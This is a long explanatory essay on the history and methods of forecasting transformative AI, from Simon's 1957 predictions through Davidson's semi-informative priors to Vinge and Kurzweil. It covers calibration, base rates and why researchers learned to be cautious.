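# Why forecasts of transformative AI are discounted, and how social attitudes shape expectations of AI

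## What is being forecast, and what it means to discount a forecast

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of whether and when artificial intelligence will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People have made them since the field began at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many scientists and engineers have discounted them. Discounting a forecast means giving it less weight than the forecaster asked for, whether or not that is justified.

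Informed people can disagree widely even about a narrow question. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, asked AI experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that a quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave 30%. Most forecasts about AI have neither a deadline nor a fairly clear test, but this question has both, so loose wording can explain little of the gap.

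### Transformative AI, AGI and HLMI

Holden Karnofsky, later co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters have since tried to make that measurable, often as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The essay *Broad Timelines* offers other thresholds: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were not the ones people intended, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. AI could easily cross these thresholds years apart.

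Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, as AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Sources set different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues require AI to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, requires it to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divide intelligence into ten domains and give each AI model a percentage score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%.

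In the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term in an earlier survey for a less demanding standard, machines that could do most human jobs about as well as an ordinary person. Such differences in wording change the answers a great deal. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

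### Four claims that debates run together

An argument about the future of AI usually contains four claims: what AI will be able to do, when, how much that will change the economy and daily life, and whether the result will be good. Beliefs about ability and timing are capability expectations, and beliefs about whether the result will be good are outcome expectations. Beliefs about economic and social change fall between the two, and people who agree about capability still disagree about how large that change will be.

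Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then reaches widely used products, and later measurably changes productivity or employment. The delays vary widely. Productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, thinks AI might pass some agreed test for AGI without changing the world very much, because people will keep adapting to it.

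The meaning of "optimist" and "pessimist" depends on the claim. An optimist about capability thinks machines will reach human level, and an optimist about dates thinks they will do it soon. A person can hold either belief without welcoming the prospect. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, expects powerful AI but fears a bad outcome. He left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI and signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he has attributed the difference between hopeful and fearful experts to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed".

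Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the industry, comes close to the opposite view, that AI will have low capability and bad outcomes. She co-wrote the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce fluent language by matching patterns, without understanding it. With Émile Torres, she has also argued that enthusiasm for advanced AI rests on an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. A much stronger model next year would support Hinton's fears and count against the view that these systems only match patterns, but it would not affect Gebru's political argument. Fisher and Severini complain that public debate skips the question of whether AGI will transform society at all and goes straight to whether it will help or harm.

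### Good grounds for doubt, and how to score it

There can be good reasons to doubt a forecast. The kind of event it predicts may be rare. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says their startup will be the next Google, when the vast majority of startups end up nothing like it. Earlier forecasters may also have done badly. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of AI dates and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from past forecasts that had already failed, including the promises of the 1950s and 1960s. Or the forecast may be too vague to be proved wrong. Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI, AI powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future", includes very little that can be checked.

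These are reasons to lower a forecast's probability, but they don't establish by how much. A reader who hears 50% could discount it to 30% or to one in a thousand. We can test whether readers discount too much by checking their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance will happen. If three in ten happen, the forecaster was too doubtful.

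The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades individual forecasts. Take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Zero is perfect, 1 is the penalty for being certain and wrong, and a permanent answer of 50% earns 0.25. Applied to the two camps on the Millennium Prize question:

| Forecast | AI solves a problem by 2040 | It does not |
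|---|---|---|
| 81% | (0.81 − 1)² = 0.036 | (0.81 − 0)² = 0.656 |
| 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.490 | (0.30 − 0)² = 0.090 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the chance is q but states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

One event cannot show who was well calibrated, and even an average score over many events can mislead. Suppose two out of twenty unlikely events happen. A forecaster who gave each a 10% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.090, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave each a 1% chance gets 0.098, which is only slightly worse, despite underestimating how often such events happen by a factor of ten. For rare and momentous events, the stated probabilities therefore need to be compared directly with the frequencies. That is not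 yet possible for AGI, because there are no past arrivals on which to grade forecasters, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a good record on short, precise questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

### What seventy years without success imply

The simplest base-rate argument for doubt is that people have tried and failed to build AGI since 1956, so they will probably not succeed soon. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession turns this argument into a number. He devised the rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

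Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and start by holding every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n failures, each value keeps weight in proportion to (1 − p)ⁿ, so the low values gain. Averaging the chance of m further failures over those weights gives:

chance of no success in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 70 and m = 10, this is 71/81, or 0.877, so the chance of success is about 12%. That chance is 1 in 72 over the next year and one half over the next 71 years.

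Davidson, who wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, did the same sum from 2020, with 64 failures behind him and 16 years to go, and got 20% by 2036. He then explained why nobody should trust it. Holding every value of p equally likely means believing, in 1956, that the first year of work had a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance. Ambitious research projects do not go like that. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the figure for the first ten years becomes 99%, although nothing about the world has changed. (After 70 years this second defect has mostly washed out: counting in months moves the 12.3% for the next decade only to 12.5%.)

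Davidson fixes this by basing the chance of success in the first year on experience with comparable projects. If that chance is 1/N, and the forecaster holds it about as loosely as Laplace's rule assumes, the formula becomes (N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1), which matches Laplace's version when N = 2. To choose N, Davidson looked at ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build, where eleven successes took a median of 75 years. He also looked at the rate of technological changes that transformed work and society, and at famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 per year. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, but they led him to a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. At 1/300, the chance of success in the next ten years after seventy years of failure is 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule.

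The start date matters as well. Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made from 2020, run as follows:

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1650 | From 1956 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The start date could be 1650, because philosophers had begun to represent reasoning in symbols, or 2000, because computing power comparable to a brain's had become affordable. The choice hardly matters if one thought AGI very hard from the outset, but otherwise it matters a lot. With Laplace's own prior, a start in 2000 gives a probability of 43%.

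Calendar years may also be the wrong unit for measuring research effort. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power have both grown fast, so the coming years will contain an outsized share of all the effort ever made. At Davidson's central setting, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8% if effort is measured in researcher-years and 15% if it is measured in computing power. His final estimate is 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. It is a weighted mixture that includes some weight on AGI being impossible.

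*Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* raises the objection that a "first trial" for AGI makes no sense, let alone one with a probability that bears on all later trials, and that the method is therefore useless. Davidson accepts that AI research is not a series of coin tosses. He argues that the trials are a convenient way to spread probability over how much total effort AGI will take, and that the result depends far more on the inputs than on the use of trials. He also tried models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence, and after a few decades they agreed with his own to within a factor of two. This answers the charge of uselessness reasonably well but, as he says himself, does not make the inputs less subjective.

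Past failure to build AGI is weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. Someone who started with a 1/300 chance of success each year would lower it only to 1/364 after 64 years of failure. According to Davidson, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% does so mainly because they assumed, before research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The method doesn't support high confidence that AGI will arrive soon either, because that requires evidence about how close AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which the method deliberately leaves out. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were then far from AGI. Later measurements favor higher figures, because the length of tasks that AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

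### The burden of proof, and the missing field

Karnofsky takes seriously the reaction that forecasts of transformative AI are just too wild, and has had it himself. He interprets it as a claim that some simple way of looking at the question makes transformative AI very unlikely, so the arguments for it have to be good enough to overcome that. In 2021 he gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A sceptic can reply that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries and does not change that abruptly. Karnofsky answers that growth mostly accelerated over longer stretches of history, though he grants that this objection makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

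Karnofsky relies on Davidson to account for the record of failure. Davidson's central estimates are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky calls them lower than his own, "but not much lower", and concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous. That is fair for 2036 but too favorable to his own case for the later dates. Moving from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 multiplies the odds by almost seven, and moving from 20% to two thirds for 2100 multiplies them by eight. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Davidson's AGI is a harder target than Karnofsky's AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. The rest has to come from evidence about AI itself, chiefly a projection of the cost of training brain-sized models and a survey of AI researchers. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review by outsiders, found his probabilities reasonable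 in light of the reports he cites, which leaves open whether those reports are right.

Karnofsky concedes in *AI Timelines* that there is no established field of AI forecasting. The question draws on computer science, neuroscience, economic history and probability theory, and no job or credential covers them all. He argues that leaving it to AI researchers would be like asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. They know part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity from building the technology. He sympathises with sceptics who find the discussion small and insular and want to wait until hundreds of experts reach a consensus, but he argues against waiting because AI may arrive before the consensus does. He adds that wider attention is the best way to draw out a fatal objection, and that if people always ignored claims that lacked a consensus, no new truth would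 ever have left the fringe.

Those are good reasons to investigate, but they don't support any particular probability. Outside experts reviewed most of the reports behind Karnofsky's figures, though many of the reports came from the organisation he helped to run, as he discloses. The lack of an established field is a reason for a wide range of estimates, and it doesn't support a sceptic's 1% any more than it supports Karnofsky's 50%.

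People who expect transformative AI soon also discount forecasts. *The case for AGI by 2030* dismisses one group's forecast as "pretty weak evidence" on the grounds that its members had made very wrong predictions about computing power, seemed to know little about AI and were selected for their skill at forecasting near-term political events. Sceptics give the same kinds of reasons, track record and relevant knowledge, for discounting the forecasts of people who expect transformative AI soon.

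### Motives

Both sides also accuse each other of believing what suits them. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth, such as money or peace of mind. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a cruder charge of self-interest, saying that some company heads warn about AI because regulation would protect them from competitors. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that keeps a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to. An engineer whose colleagues laugh at talk of AGI has something to lose by taking it seriously, and a member of a community formed around the expectation of AGI has something to lose by doubting it. Showing that such motives influenced anyone's estimate takes separate evidence, because a person with a stake in a forecast can still be right about it.

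## 1956 to 1990: early promises, failed forecasts and the caution they left

Many technical people distrust forecasts about AI because some of the field's founders made bold ones that proved wrong. The best-known forecasts come from a speech that Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He wrote it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

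They had some evidence. They and the programmer Clifford Shaw had written a program that found proofs of theorems. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon also listed computers that played a fair game of checkers, designed small electric motors and composed music. He warned that there were still very few successful examples, but he expected that in a "visible future" machines would handle every kind of problem that the human mind had tackled.

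Simon's broadest forecast was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do. Writers often cite it from a 1965 book, which puts the deadline at 1985, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence is not very strong, because comparative advantage determines who does which job even when machines can do all of them, and Simon himself distinguished what machines could do from what it would be economical to have them do. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon predicted that the technical ability to replace people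 in every function of an organisation would arrive in "much less than 25 years".

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, though Muehlhauser could not find a copy. Darrach was certainly careless, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that Shakey, a robot that could barely manage straight corridors, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions. Minsky later remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that AI might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for this dates from 1981.

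The mathematician I. J. Good at least stated his uncertainty. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would be built within a century. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years, with a range of about 13 to 30. By 1970 he had moved his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Thirty years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
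| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
| Critics value a computer's music (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Depends on the critics |
| Most psychological theories are programs, or statements about programs (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Missed, though the wording is loose |
| A really useful artificial brain (Good) | 1959 | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
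| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1960 | 1980 | Missed |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky) | 1967 | About the 1990s | Missed |
| A machine as intelligent as an average person (attributed to Minsky) | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Missed, if he said it |

Only the chess forecast has both a firm deadline and a test that nobody could dispute. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found that other old long-range forecasts were also often worded too loosely to score.

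### What other researchers expected

Most researchers published no dated forecasts. The best evidence of what they thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Donald Michie, head of Britain's leading AI laboratory, reported it the next year in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected a computer with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

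The median answer among Michie's respondents was fifty years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was further away than the median in almost every survey since. She knew of only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so if Michie's respondents disagreed with the famous founders, the founders were probably unusual.

The respondents look less cautious today than they did when Grace wrote. The 59% who chose fifty years or less were too early, because no system matched an adult in every area by 2022, fifty years after the 1972 poll. The respondents also seem to have had only five dates to choose from, and nobody appears to have asked how confident they were. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. And since the poll took place sixteen years after the Dartmouth meeting, it doesn't show what researchers believed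 in 1957.

Some scientists had doubted the founders from the start. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's chapter on Simon, the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to write of machines that think, learn and create without defining those words. In a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, a chess player says he laughed at the chess forecast because he knew too much about chess.

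At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that he was too pessimistic. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted" and asked whether he would live long enough to see them win their bets. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, had similar doubts. He thought recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which large groups of components performed a function together. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

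### What the critics got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for RAND in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He argued that people understand things using context that they never state, and perhaps cannot state, so programmers cannot simply write it down. According to The New Atlantis' *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, he noticed that computers could prove theorems but were much worse than four-year-olds at answering questions about a children's story.

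Michie took an example of this difficulty from the AI researcher Terry Winograd. City councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. The grammar is the same in both, so a reader relies on knowledge of councils and revolutions to tell who is meant. Michie and his colleagues concluded that programs needed more knowledge, but Dreyfus doubted that anyone could supply it as a list of facts and rules.

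Muehlhauser judged the 1965 report's criticisms of the methods of the day largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected little from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger. He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to the report, and had often misrepresented it when they did.

Dreyfus's careless wording made it easier to apply his argument to all machines. He often said something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running hand-written symbolic rules. Taken literally, that claim has proved wrong. The New Atlantis describes ChatGPT, which runs on digital computers, correctly working out that "it" means the raincoat in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet". Its developers had trained it on text and had not written out the relevant facts about bathtubs. Dreyfus was right about the prospects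 of hand-written rules, but extending his argument to all machines was a much larger claim.

Skeptics could be right about the forecast dates even when their arguments were weak. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published an attack on AI that relied on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. Muehlhauser objects that if brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, machines may be able to as well.

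In "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher himself, mocked colleagues for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A routine called UNDERSTAND looks impressive whether or not it understands anything. This was a more practical version of Bellman's complaint, and it explains how honest researchers could mislead themselves as well as their sponsors, though it does not establish how far off real understanding was. McDermott also wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and so on the border of crackpottery.

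The most damaging attack came in a 1973 report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill, which the British government's Science Research Council had commissioned. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Lighthill supported practical automation and computer studies of the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious work meant to join them into a general science of machine intelligence.

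Michie himself described the "combinatorial explosion" as an inherent obstacle in his field. The number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that methods which work on a toy problem fail on a realistic one. Researchers later found that many of AI's central problems were hard in a precise mathematical sense, which ended hopes of a clever shortcut. Lighthill was therefore right that success in small demonstrations did not amount to progress towards general intelligence. But he could not infer from the failure of those methods whether others would work.

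### Two losses of funding

AI research needed expensive computers and produced almost nothing that could be sold, so it depended on a few government sponsors. Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee sponsored by American agencies, found no immediate prospect of translating general scientific text by machine, and the government stopped funding the research. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA, the defence agency that had paid for most American AI, from supporting research without a direct military purpose. The British government, relying on Lighthill's report, ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

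Haigh argues that the first AI winter, which many histories date from 1974 to 1980, never happened. Membership in the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978, much faster than membership in the society as a whole.

Membership figures are a better measure of interest than of funding, and Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers and graduates later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the whole field could have come to remember a shock that hit only a few institutions.

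Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Haigh describes the boom in a later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program called R1, or XCON, to configure computer orders. The program started with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a national project to build intelligent computers, and ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promoted the initiative to Congress by promising military uses and tested it on self-driving vehicles.

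In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether the AI boom would end badly, and published the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott opened it by describing a worst case, which he thought unlikely. Within five years, autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon its computing program, every startup would close, and sponsors would refuse to fund any AI research. Researchers would rush to rename their projects. Some researchers already called this scenario an "AI winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

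The panel disagreed about whether and how disappointment would lead to funding cuts. Roger Schank of Yale thought public opinion was irrelevant and worried about large companies, which were forming AI groups from people, many of whom had read one book on the subject. He feared that when these groups produced little, the companies' presidents would complain to the leaders of the Defense Department. John McDermott, who had built R1, expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA thought government funding would continue and probably increase.

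Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario largely came true. DARPA abandoned the autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned its computing research towards fast numerical calculation. Companies found that expert systems, though designed to replace experts, needed new experts to maintain them. DEC had 59 technical staff on this work by 1989, and few other firms could afford that. The market for expert systems collapsed. Federal budget cuts also played a part, so broken promises were not the only cause.

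Researchers did rename their work. Promoters had already offered "expert systems" as a less controversial label than AI, and by 2010 references to artificial intelligence in English-language texts had fallen to less than a third of their peak. Work on neural networks, which led to the systems of the 2010s, continued as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". This was partly from fear of sponsors, but AI had also come to mean symbolic rules, and a leading 1983 textbook dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences, so researchers working on such networks had little claim to the name.

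### Why caution became the norm

A researcher who exaggerates may win a grant, but if the promise fails, sponsors may cut off colleagues who promised nothing. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce the field had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Because one researcher's failed promise can hurt everyone's funding, colleagues have a reason to restrain one another. Schank told the 1984 panel that Eugene Charniak had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he admitted to the panel that he had not.

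Researchers face no comparable penalty for being too cautious. One who predicts that something will take fifty years, and sees it done in twenty, embarrasses no one else and will probably share in the new funding.

Suppose a researcher who announces a coming breakthrough gains one unit of credit if it arrives and loses ten if it doesn't. The researcher gains on average only if the probability p satisfies p > 10(1 − p), which means p above 10/11, or about 91%. The figures are invented, but with any large imbalance a researcher who thinks the chance is 50% will stay as silent as one who thinks it is 1%. Outsiders who take this silence for disbelief will discount forecasts of the breakthrough too much.

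Several pieces of evidence fit this account. Muehlhauser found that experts rarely discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and that older researchers cautioned younger ones against overclaiming during the next boom. In 1977 McCarthy said AI would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take five to 500 years, a range too wide to be easily proved wrong. When ten researchers and industry figures met in Italy in 1972 to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, they said it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. The historical study *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* calls that claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to the participants' funding. The norm lasted, and a blogger who posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) thought the panel's words still described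 the feelings of many AI researchers.

Researchers were also cautious because the problems had turned out to be hard. Respondents to Michie's poll gave a median forecast of fifty years in 1972, before Lighthill reported and Congress restricted ARPA, so at least some of the caution came from experience in the laboratory and preceded the worst of the cuts.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine can do it. Early AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. But Deep Blue's win over Kasparov seemed less remarkable once people who studied the match learned how much human effort had gone into tuning the machine to beat him in particular. The New Atlantis calls this the "man-behind-the-curtain effect". Expert systems were discounted in the same way while they were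 still selling. In 1984, a *Fortune* writer argued that they had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs.

This makes the record of AI forecasts look worse than it is. If people stop calling each success AI, and researchers sell working products under other names, mostly failures remain under the heading "AI". Someone who judges the next forecast by that record will give the forecast too little weight.

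But people who reclassify a task are sometimes right. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the belief that chess would lead to general intelligence was wrong, and observers who came to think less of chess as a test had learned something. Not every refusal to call a program intelligent is a case of the AI effect, either. Michie listed seven abilities that an intelligent system should have, including planning and recovering from errors. He then ruled out the software that guided Apollo to the Moon because it scored well on only one. He wrote that walking to the tobacconist's and back would be harder, because anything might happen on the way. He had published the idea behind his test two years earlier, so he was not changing his standard in response to a success.

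A fair judge should check whether the task the forecaster named was achieved by the date given, and consider separately whether success brought the wider abilities people expected. Simon and Newell were right about what computers would achieve in chess, but their date was thirty years too early.

### How much the early failures should count

Muehlhauser read histories of the field, traced many forecasts to their original sources, and found only partial support for the common story that AI researchers have wrongly promised human-level machines within twenty years ever since 1956. The overoptimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. But of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined, only five came from the earliest AI scientists, and only three dated from 1971 to 1992. Those three relied on projections of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The boom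 of the 1980s was mainly about selling narrow programs, so its collapse is evidence about the promises made for those programs rather than about forecasts of human-level machines.

The collection is a poor sample, because 41 of the forecasts came from a close-knit group of futurists and from one blogger's interviews, and the search for forecasts began in circles connected to them. This also weakens Armstrong and Sotala's later comparison of expert and failed predictions, which used much the same material. The forecasts from the early years are probably biased towards optimism because, as Muehlhauser suggests, scientists who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

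He also asked whether a careful outsider could have known better at the time. He thinks that with fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have come closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He concedes that he cannot know how Dreyfus would have seemed to someone who didn't know what the next fifty years would bring. His estimate is a guess made with hindsight, but Pierce, a self-declared non-expert, did resist the founders' optimism at the time.

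The failed forecasts give some reason to doubt later ones, but they are easy to count twice, because the base-rate argument already includes the fact that nobody has built AGI since 1956. The forecasts add evidence that eminent researchers can be badly wrong about their own field, particularly when they reason from a few demonstrations to general intelligence. This is a good reason to discount a later forecast that rests on similar reasoning or on its author's reputation, but a much weaker reason to discount one that rests on measured trends.

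## 1990 to 2016: forecasts of superintelligence from outside mainstream AI

After the AI winters, few AI researchers publicly forecast human-level machines, and people outside their laboratories took over the subject. The best-known forecasters of the next 25 years were a mathematician who wrote science fiction, an inventor, a self-taught essayist and an Oxford philosopher. They worked alone or in small institutes funded largely by private donors, so an embarrassing forecast did not threaten any AI laboratory's funding.

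General intelligence had become a distant goal for mainstream AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes it as a long-term guiding idea for a field that worked on specific problems. Only a small minority pursued it directly, usually under the label "artificial general intelligence". Simon and Minsky had forecast machines that would match people, but forecasters outside the field now predicted superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

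### Good's intelligence explosion

The central argument came from I. J. Good, the mathematician who had guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned as follows:

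1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than they are.
3. It can therefore design a better machine than the one they built.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He hoped to see it, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

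The fourth step is the weakest, because it assumes that gains don't shrink quickly from one generation to the next, which Good's first three steps don't establish. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. If every generation repeats that gain, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as capable as the first machine. If each gain is half the size of the one before, no successor is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first machine.

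The argument also contains no date, but Good separately judged it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He thought the designers would first need to understand the brain or human thought better, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning and memory. The website Boys Who Cried AI, in *I. J. Good*, correctly lists his forecast among the failures, but the missed date is not evidence about what an ultraintelligent machine would do.

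### Forecasts from computer hardware

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four routes, including close links between people and computers and biological improvements to the human mind. Three of the four depended largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on its steady progress over the previous decades.

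His thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. No machine had surpassed people in every area by then, so the forecast failed on any ordinary reading. A defender could argue that the "technological means" already existed but nobody had used them yet.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most detailed forecasts of this kind in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He treated evolution, technology and computing as parts of one accelerating process, and relied heavily on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

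Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, say that the main evidence for Kurzweil's general law was Kurzweil's own expertise. They also distinguish progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs new ideas. People forecast the first kind fairly well, and Moore's law is an extreme example. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof needs an insight nobody has had. A forecast of AI from hardware trends is therefore sound only if AI needs no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often did not address whether it does.

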